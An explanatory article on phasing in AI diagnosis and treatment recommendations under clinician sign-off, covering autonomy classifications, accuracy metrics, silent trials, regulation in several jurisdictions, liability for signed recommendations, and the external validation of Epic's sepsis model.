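# AI diagnosis and treatment advice under clinician sign-off: how hospitals introduce it, test it and reduce review

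## What clinician sign-off means and how AI advice is phased in

AI clinical decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Under clinician sign-off, the recommendation has no effect until a licensed clinician records an approval. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compares this to an older practice in which, in some settings, a senior physician must co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes.

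Sign-off lets a hospital start using an AI system before it knows how far to trust the system's advice. Sign-off also takes up clinicians' time, and a hospital that has used a system for some months without trouble will want to know whether a doctor still needs to approve every case.

Evidence on that question is thin. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) counted 8,532 registered trials involving AI in medicine, of which only 768 concerned systems that recommend treatment. The counts are approximate because language models assigned most of the labels. Evidence is thinner still for products already on the market. According to a University of Toronto analysis reported by HealthDay (2026), researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of three of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by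 December 2025.

### One patient, one order

In an invented case, a 62-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a fever and a cough. A nurse enters her temperature and oxygen level, and the software adds her age, medicines and past results from the electronic record. It returns a probable diagnosis of pneumonia and a draft order for amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. The pharmacy cannot see the order until the physician signs it. The physician listens to the patient's chest, looks at the X-ray and asks about allergies. The patient remembers a rash and swelling after penicillin years ago at another hospital, which are not in her record. The physician keeps the diagnosis, changes the antibiotic and signs the order.

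The physician could also have accepted the draft unchanged or rejected it. Rejecting or changing a recommendation is an override, and a hospital that logs overrides can count them. But the log would not show that a physician had signed without asking about allergies, because the entry would be a valid sign-off like any other.

Sign-off arrangements differ in when the clinician gets involved and what their approval triggers. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a language model that takes the patient's history but gives no individual diagnosis or plan. An overseeing physician then either signs off a message to the patient or arranges a consultation. At a pilot clinic in Al-Ahsa, Saudi Arabia, a doctor must also approve the AI's plan before it reaches the patient. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) separates models that offer advice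 as text from those that fetch the chart, draft an order or referral and pause for approval. A clinician who receives text advice still has to write the order, which gives them a second chance to notice a mistake, whereas approval is the last step when the model has drafted the order.

This changes the clinician's job from making the decision to supervising it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, compares the change to aviation in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots went from flying the plane to monitoring the autopilot. That shift brought new kinds of error, including missed warnings and the loss of manual skill, and the industry needed research, redesign and training to deal with them.

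### Risk alerts, image readers and language models

A risk alert uses data from the record to calculate a probability, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when it passes a threshold. It can fail by warning too often, by failing to warn when it should, or by giving probabilities that no longer match what happens to patients. The last fault can be hard to see. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, review a study in which the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones while the model still ranked patients about as well as before. Successful alerts also distort the data used to judge them. As Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a sepsis warning may prompt early treatment, after which the patient does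 well, and a model retrained on that result may learn that such patients were never at much risk.

AI image readers mark or classify findings on a scan, and their errors tend to depend on the image. One study in the review by El Arab and colleagues linked false positives to scanner make and image artefacts. Another found that a system with high apparent overall accuracy had hidden failures on abnormal bones and joints. A radiologist can check the system's output against the same image, but a physician who receives a sepsis score has only the patient and the chart to check it against.

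Language models that propose diagnoses and plans write fluently even when they are wrong. AHRQ warns of outputs that look plausible but are clinically inappropriate, and El Arab and colleagues describe a radiology study in which a model sometimes reasoned correctly but then stated the wrong conclusion. In a study of brain scans, help from a language model raised average performance but also led to some wrongly changed decisions. A model can also give different answers to the same question, as Fosset and colleagues point out, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee the same answer in the clinic. And a plan contains several claims (the diagnosis, the drug, the dose, the follow-up), any of which may be wrong.

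### Degrees of autonomy

A system's degree of autonomy is how much it may do before, or without, a clinician's decision. Bitterman and colleagues proposed a scale for it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) lists the scale's five degrees as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The scale is based on risk. It is meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation, according to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from a Harvard research programme. Verdicchio and Perin oppose full automation in medicine because, they argue, responsibility has to stay with people who have meaningful control.

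The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts software by its output, because it needs wording for the codes under which US clinicians bill. Its classes appear in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data and leaves all interpretation to the clinician. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data independently and recommends a diagnosis or an action, at one of three levels:

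- Level I: a clinician must implement or reject the recommendation.
- Level II: the action is impending, and a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it.
- Level III: the software starts the action itself, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

The number of billing codes that use these classes has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

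The two schemes classify systems that need sign-off differently. Suppose software suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia and treatment with amoxicillin, then waits for a physician's approval. On the scale of Bitterman and colleagues it is clinical decision support, at least by name, but the AMA classes it as autonomous, Level I. A buyer who reads "autonomous" in a brochure therefore cannot tell whether a doctor approves each case, and has to ask what the software can do before anyone signs. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* addresses that question more directly with its "draft-for-sign-off" category, in which the software cannot write to any outside system without explicit approval, drafts look clearly different from approved text, and the hospital keeps every version and edit for audit.

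### Counting right and wrong

To score a recommendation, a hospital needs a reference standard, which is an independent judgement or test result that settles whether the recommendation was right. Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the condition according to the reference standard.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
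| System does not flag | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same system flags 9 of them along with 99 healthy people. Eleven in twelve flags are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. This is one reason for local validation, which means testing a system on the hospital's own patients and data before relying on it.

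If clinicians review only the patients the system flags, no one makes a sign-off decision about the 10 missed patients in the table. The reference standard should also be independent of the system. If the "correct" diagnosis comes from a physician who has already seen the system's answer, every case in which that answer swayed the physician counts as a success.

Clinicians can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong recommendations, or under-rely on it by rejecting right ones. The aim is to avoid both through calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's accuracy. Experiments have produced automation bias in clinicians, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Sign-off work seems vulnerable to this bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, warns that checking AI drafts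 can become passive.

### From old records to unreviewed action

Most proposals for introducing these systems give the software more freedom to act as evidence accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), whose authors all work for a health AI company, starts with monitoring, moves to recommendations that humans review in full, and ends with limited direct action under continued supervision. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, on software that guides gallbladder surgery, adds that the evidence should be stronger the closer the output comes to an irreversible act. In practice, the process usually has five stages.

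Testing on past records is cheap and can't hurt anyone. The developer or hospital runs the system on old cases with known outcomes and scores its answers. Rokach placed 3,259 trials, 38% of the total, at this stage. Such a test supports a claim about performance on those data but not, according to El Arab and colleagues, a claim that routine use is safe. Old records can also make a system look better than it is, because they may include information that arrived after the advice was needed, such as a 6 p.m. blood result when the system would have had to advise at noon.

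In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients' data while its output stays hidden from the clinicians treating them. This tests it on the hospital's actual mix of patients and quality of scans, which past data may not capture, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes. El Arab and colleagues cite a model whose performance deteriorated markedly at its first silent evaluation. Because the clinicians don't see the advice, a silent trial can't be used to measure how they would respond to it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) also describes huge variation in how teams run such trials and a lack of clear guidelines.

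Once the system is in live use and clinicians sign off every case, the hospital can measure how often they accept, edit or reject the advice, how long checking takes, and whether recommendations arrive in time to be useful. Rokach found 3,368 trials of this general kind, in which AI informs live decisions. These trials measure the clinician and the system together. The system's own accuracy is harder to judge from the results, because its advice now affects patients' treatment.

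When a hospital moves to reviewing a sample, most recommendations take effect without a clinician checking them. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of common errors, but it often misses rare ones. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has about a three-in-four chance of containing none. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) instead favours letting AI handle some types of case alone and sending the rest to clinicians, based on the clinical context as well as the software's confidence.

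When an AI system acts without prior review, the hospital has to learn of errors from outcomes, complaints and monitoring. It must also watch for performance drift, a change in accuracy after deployment caused by changes in patients, data, practice or the model. Using a separate scale of autonomy, Rokach counted 184 trials of systems that adjust treatment without a human decision each time, 125 of them for glucose control in diabetes. In glucose control, a sensor shows within hours whether the last dose of insulin was right, but a wrong diagnosis may give no sign for months. The success of automatic insulin delivery is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital stopped reviewing diagnoses.

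### Results with a reviewer, arguments for none

A recurring difficulty is that hospitals gather results on an AI system while a clinician is checking it, then use those results to argue that the clinician is not needed.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Clinicians correct 40 of them, so 10 wrong recommendations reach patients, a rate of 1%. Without review the rate would be 5%, so the 1% rate makes the system look safer than it is on its own. But clinicians also overrule good advice. If they had also replaced 60 correct recommendations with wrong ones, 70 patients would have had the wrong treatment with review and 50 without it. Dropping review would then have helped, assuming the errors were equally serious. A hospital cannot tell from patients' outcomes alone whether review is preventing more errors than it adds. A low override rate doesn't settle the question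 either, because it could mean that the system is accurate or that clinicians have stopped checking its advice.

A hospital can measure the AI's own performance by scoring each recommendation as it stood before the clinician reviewed it, against a reference standard independent of both. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians working with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI performed alone. Even with a result for the AI alone, a hospital would need to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new way of working is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance.

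*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) finds that governments are already moving towards AI that prescribes on its own, even though the research literature has no criteria for evaluating a fully autonomous prescriber. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* reports that oversight rules do not clearly define how human review should change as a system gains autonomy, or how much review is needed for it to be meaningful.

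## Choosing the task and checking what the rules allow

Until a hospital knows how accurate an AI system is, it should use the system for tasks where mistakes do limited harm and are noticed quickly. It should therefore compare candidate tasks by how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt a patient, whether staff could reverse it, how soon they would learn whether the AI was right, how common the condition is, and which patients to leave out.

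### Sore throats and sepsis

A hospital could start with software that recommends whether to give antibiotics for a sore throat, or with software that warns ward staff that an inpatient may be developing sepsis.

| | Sore throat treatment | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Usually an unnecessary antibiotic or a few more days of symptoms; rarely, an allergic reaction or a missed abscess | A missed case can end in organ failure or death; a false alarm can mean needless antibiotics |
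| Reversing it | Staff can usually stop or start the antibiotic next day | Often impossible after a few hours' delay |
| Learning the truth | A throat culture takes a day or two | Days, and experts may disagree |
| How common | About 3 in 10 children and 1 in 10 adults with a sore throat have strep, the main bacterial cause | Varies by ward; often a few inpatients in 100 |
| Whom to exclude at first | Infants, and anyone with trouble breathing or swallowing, weak immunity, past rheumatic fever or a penicillin allergy | Children, if the developer tested only adults; patients already on treatment for sepsis; patients receiving only comfort care |

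The sore throat task is safer than the sepsis alert mainly because the hospital can exclude most of the dangerous cases in advance. A nurse can ask about breathing, swallowing and allergies before the software gives any advice. The hospital can't exclude the sepsis patients in most danger, because they are the ones the alert is meant to find.

An exclusion only works if staff can apply it without the AI's help. The woman with pneumonia in the earlier example had a penicillin allergy that was missing from her record, so a rule that searched the record would not have excluded her. Exclusions also limit what a hospital can learn from a pilot, since good results in healthy adults don't show how well the system works for infants. The hospital should count the patients it excludes. If it excludes more than half, the system may save too little work to be worth running.

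How soon a hospital can check the software's answer depends partly on which test results the software uses. If it uses a rapid strep test, the hospital can't check the answer against that same test and has to wait for a culture. A culture can also mislead, because some people whose sore throat is caused by a virus carry strep bacteria harmlessly. No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so reviewers usually have to judge from the chart afterwards.

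Suppose a system for detecting strep throat and a system for detecting sepsis each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 children with sore throats, 300 of whom have strep, the first system flags 270 who have it and 70 who don't, so about four flags in five are correct. Among 1,000 inpatients, 20 of whom are developing sepsis, the second flags 18 of those 20 and 98 other patients, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. Collecting 100 true cases to estimate sensitivity would take about 330 children but 5,000 inpatients.

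Sepsis may still be worth choosing, because an earlier warning could save a life. Software has little to add to a decision about a sore throat, which a physician can often make in a minute or two. A missed sepsis alert may also do less harm than the table suggests, because if nurses keep up their usual observations, a patient whom the software misses is no worse off than before the hospital bought it. But staff may start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. A hospital that often recognises sepsis late could reasonably start there, provided it keeps the old checks and accepts a longer silent trial. For most others, the sore throat task is a better way to find out whether their logging, exclusions and sign-off work.

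Whichever task it picks, the hospital should write down where the software's part begins and ends. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Sector* (2018) requires healthcare providers to state where AI enters the process, the roles of the physician and the AI, and the boundary between them. For sore throats, the software might draft a prescription after the nurse's questions. The physician would examine the throat and sign the prescription, and the software could not send anything to the pharmacy itself.

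### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

The 2018 policy classifies AI in healthcare as "supportive technology", which it defines as technology where a human makes the final decision and must "be responsible for any actions taken by the technology". This comes close to requiring a clinician to sign every recommendation.

The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's later *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) gives hospitals more discretion. It applies to every licensed healthcare organisation in the emirate that develops, buys or deploys AI. Systems must always work under human oversight, with a way to override them and a record for audit, and clinicians "should retain ultimate decision-making authority". But the standard accepts either a "human-in-the-loop" or a "human-on-the-loop" without defining either term. In common use, a human in the loop approves each action, while a human on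 the loop watches and can step in. A hospital therefore can't tell from the standard alone whether every recommendation needs a signature. The standard also cites a newer AI policy from June 2025, so the hospital should check which parts of the 2018 text still apply.

Risk ratings matter as much as the wording on oversight. The standard requires a hospital to assess the risk, add controls and then rate the risk that remains:

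- Very high: the hospital may not deploy the system.
- High: the system needs conformity assessments before and after deployment, in coordination with the department.
- Medium: the hospital must apply safeguards and report the risk.
- Low or very low: formal reporting is unnecessary, but monitoring continues.

Listing clinician sign-off as a control could lower a sepsis alert's risk rating by one level. The lower rating is justified only if clinicians catch the system's errors, which the hospital won't know before a pilot. It would be more cautious to rate the system at first as if reviewers missed half of its wrong recommendations, and to revise the rating once the pilot has results.

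Some of the standard's other requirements could rule out a product before anyone tests it. Servers, including backups, must be in the UAE, and development and support teams may connect remotely only from inside the country. Hospitals must tell patients when AI contributes to a clinical decision and, where applicable, that they can opt out. Clinicians need training that covers the system's limits, how to override it and cases in which healthcare AI failed. The standard was due for revision in October 2026, so a hospital should check that it has the current version.

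That same month, the department published an AI Clinician Framework. Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026) describes it as covering the research, authorisation and oversight of AI systems that perform clinical activities, with physicians remaining accountable. Yesil (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment*, adds that it requires referral pathways so that complex cases go to a human physician. Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, presents the framework as a route to deployment, while the news headline presents it as a guide to research. Permission to study a system under a research protocol does not allow a hospital to use it in routine care. Before planning around the framework, a hospital should therefore ask the department whether an authorisation covers research or routine care, and whether a physician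 must approve each recommendation or may supervise many at once.

In Saudi Arabia, the Food and Drug Authority's guidance on AI and machine-learning devices (MDS-G010) treats software as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Such software needs marketing authorisation. The developer has to show that the output is clinically meaningful and that the software calculates it correctly and performs as claimed in the intended patients. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but a hospital should check that the authorised use matches its own task. Authorisation for adults with respiratory symptoms, for example, would not cover children. The hospital still has to decide who signs off and what information they base that decision on.

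### The United States, the European Union and Britain

US law makes the reviewer's ability to check the advice part of the test for whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
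- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how it applies these conditions. For the last one, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the input data, how the software reaches its output, and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also be able to see relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to be exempt, because the clinician may not have time to review its advice. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends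 to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that applies a published guideline to typed symptoms and a strep test result could fall outside FDA regulation if it shows the physician the guideline and the facts it used, but not if it analyses a photograph of the throat. A sepsis alert will probably count as a medical device, because staff must act on it quickly and it often draws on patterns in monitoring data.

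The last condition is harder to apply to language models, because a model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A physician who reads only that explanation is checking one piece of the model's output against another. A link to the guideline, shown next to the patient's results, lets the physician check the answer independently. Even then, the condition only requires that the software make this check possible, so a product can meet it in a clinic where nobody has time for it. The FDA also does not review exempt products, so the hospital has to rely more on its own testing.

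Much diagnostic and treatment software will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which would rule out a junior doctor who may approve the system's advice but not reject it.

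These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and the existing device rules apply in the meantime. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising device law so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. A hospital that buys a system on a five-year contract should still ask the supplier how it will meet Article 14.

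In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, had set it up a year earlier. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants staged authorisation, which it likens to L-plates for learner drivers. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. The regulator would then have a say in when supervision is relaxed, which hospitals might otherwise decide alone.

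The commission also had evidence on what the public expects. In workshops that the Health Foundation, a research charity, held with 78 people, participants put accuracy first and considered human oversight essential for using AI. The group was small, but the commission's wider consultation of more than 12,000 people also found that support depended on meaningful oversight.

The UK's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations, but this does not change the law. The government has so far committed only to exploring new pathways on staged authorisation, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Draft guidance on updating models is due by the end of 2026, and the MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how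 to classify them.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's finding that developers have declared many of their own AI products Class I, the lowest-risk class. As a result, the risks and benefits of these products are poorly understood, and the commission thinks some need more than self-registration. A supplier's statement that its product is "registered with the MHRA" may therefore mean that no outside body has assessed it. Some voice tools fall outside device regulation because they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest billing-style clinical codes for a clinician to review. A hospital should not assume that software that proposes a diagnosis is also exempt.

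### Who answers for a signed recommendation

In England and Wales, AI software cannot be sued. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there. An injured patient could instead sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer, and more than one of them may be liable for the same injury.

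Suppose the patient with pneumonia had received the amoxicillin and had a severe reaction. If the physician signed without asking about allergies, the patient could claim negligence, and the hospital would usually be liable for its employee. If the patient had told the clinic about her allergy but a faulty connection kept it off the physician's screen, her claim would more likely be against the hospital or its supplier. If a software update had doubled the dose, the developer might be liable for a defective product, but the physician would also have to explain why they signed for an unusual dose.

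Liability rules depend on the country. The National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy's *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) covers the three countries' liability models separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to patients than the current law and expressly covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. In the UK, product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has issued guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply when AI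 is in use.

Doctors' organisations object that sign-off can make someone liable for an error they had no real chance to prevent. Suppose a physician has 40 AI recommendations to sign during a clinic, and checking each one carefully takes three minutes, or two hours in total. If the rota allows only 40 minutes, the physician can skim them all or check about a third properly, but will still have to sign all 40. Even with more time, a physician who sees a risk score without the data behind it may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

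Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician in this position. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes her welcoming the view of Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability away from doctors, but the arithmetic of the 40 cases is the same whoever presents it. The commission's members also agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to its *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

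One reply is that a signature has never made a doctor responsible for everything that goes wrong. Negligence generally depends on whether the clinician took reasonable care, so a physician who examined the patient, asked the right questions and was misled by a hidden software fault has a defence. There are also good reasons to keep clinicians answerable. Unlike anyone at the software company, they can ask about allergies and notice that the patient looks sicker than the record suggests. They would have less reason to check if signing carried no responsibility. Patient Safety Learning reports that health professionals told the commission that clinical accountability should be kept, although respondents strongly agreed that accountability should not rest with one person or institution.

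The commission proposes dividing responsibility according to who controls each risk. HTN describes a proposal that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out the risk controls each side has promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. Under this approach, the developer is responsible for faults in the software, the hospital for the time and information it gives reviewers, and the clinician for errors a careful person could have caught with that time and information.

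This is good in principle, but it only partly protects the signer. A contract between a hospital and a supplier does not stop a patient from suing the physician, and the supplier may insist on a low cap on what it will pay. There is also no settled professional standard yet for how thoroughly a clinician should check an AI draft, so a physician cannot be sure in advance what a court would consider reasonable. Before the first live case, clinicians asked to sign should therefore have in writing how much time the hospital has set aside for each review, what the supplier will pay for, and their indemnity provider's confirmation that it covers this use. The hospital should also record what was on the screen when they signed, including the software version. If it cannot provide enough time for a real check, it should choose a smaller task or wait.

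## Testing the system before clinicians see its output

A supplier's accuracy figures come from the patients, scanners and records the supplier used. Before relying on them, a hospital can test the system on its own past cases and then run a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Many hospitals don't report doing either. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a review of how leading Chinese hospitals use the language model DeepSeek, found a clear statement of testing before deployment for only 21 of 58 models. An American sepsis alert is the best-known example of a system that spread through hospitals before outsiders had tested it.

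### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

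Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 of their own hospitalisations and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. About 12% of those alerts were correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time.

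The gap arose largely because the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. When a later study by Kamran and colleagues counted only the original model's predictions from before treatment, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

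Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it covers all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, criticised Epic for using a definition that mattered little to patients, not for getting its analysis wrong. A hospital that reads a supplier's AUC therefore needs to ask how the supplier decided who had the condition, and from what time.

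Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but the right settings differed greatly between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could have raised far too many alerts or missed most of its cases. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

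### Setting the pass mark

The hospital should write down a specific question and a pass mark before anyone sees a result, because almost any system can pass a test chosen afterwards. "Does the sepsis alert work?" is too vague to test. A better question would be whether the alert flags, before a clinician starts treatment, at least 80% of adults on the medical wards who develop sepsis, with no more than ten false alerts a day.

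The limit on false alerts matters as much as the target for sensitivity. As in the earlier examples, the share of alerts that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the sepsis alert described earlier, with sensitivity and specificity of 90% and 2% of patients affected, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. If 20% of patients were affected, it would be 69%. In a group of 1,000 patients:

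| Patients affected | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |

A supplier that had tested this system in an intensive care unit could truthfully advertise the results in the second row, even to a hospital that will get the results in the first row.

At 2% prevalence, higher sensitivity barely changes the share of alerts that are correct. Catching all 20 cases would raise it from 16% to 17%, while raising specificity from 90% to 98% would bring it to 48%. Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what staff do with an alert. If a nurse spends five minutes at the bedside for each one, the 116 alerts take less than ten hours and identify 18 cases of sepsis, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile. If each alert leads straight to antibiotics, 98 people get drugs they don't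 need.

Figures from real hospitals are similar to those in the first row. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and positive predictive value 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

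But that calculation counts each hospitalisation once, however often the score crosses the threshold. When the team scored predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62. Hourly scoring is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience, so hospitals should state which method their pass mark uses. Muting the alert for eight hours after it fires, a common remedy for too many alerts, lowered the AUC to 0.53 and meant that an early false alert could silence a later correct one.

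### Choosing the cases and the reference standard

The hospital should test the system on consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient in a fixed period, because staff who pick cases tend to pick clear or memorable ones. A test set in which half the patients have sepsis would also give a higher positive predictive value than the system would have on most wards, where sepsis is much less common.

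Hospitals should also count the patients whom the system cannot assess. Epic's developers advise against using the new model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and therefore excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. This is a fair way to evaluate the model, but at the site that excluded 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients means that the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

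Choosing a reference standard is harder when experts disagree about how to define the condition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one set of predictions, hidden from clinicians, against three established definitions of sepsis. The predictions came from 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of patients had sepsis, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.94, and about 6% to 11% of alerts were correct at a balanced threshold. If the hospitals had been free to choose a definition after seeing these results, they could have picked the one that made the model look best.

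Definitions that a computer can apply to the record can also miss patients whose illness nobody recognised. The definition Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with unrecognised sepsis is therefore recorded as not having it, and if the model flagged that patient, the test counts a false alert. An alert could help these patients most. To find them, physicians have to read a random sample of charts, including those of patients whom neither the software nor the staff suspected of having sepsis.

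*High Time for Pathology AI* suggests several reference standards for diagnoses on which specialists often differ: agreement among a panel of experts, additional laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. With a panel, two readers should judge each case separately without seeing the AI's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The hospital should publish how often the first two agreed. If they agreed on only 85% of cases, a system's 95% agreement with one of them means little.

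Overall figures can also hide groups for whom the system works badly. At the Boston-area hospitals, the Epic model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34. It caught 67% in patients over 69, but also flagged about a third of those in that age group who did not have sepsis. A single threshold for all ages was too high for the younger group and too low for the older one. The model also ranked patients less accurately in departments that treat sicker patients. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital should therefore break its results down by age, sex, ethnicity, department and equipment, and give the number of true cases in each group so that readers can see which figures are based on few patients.

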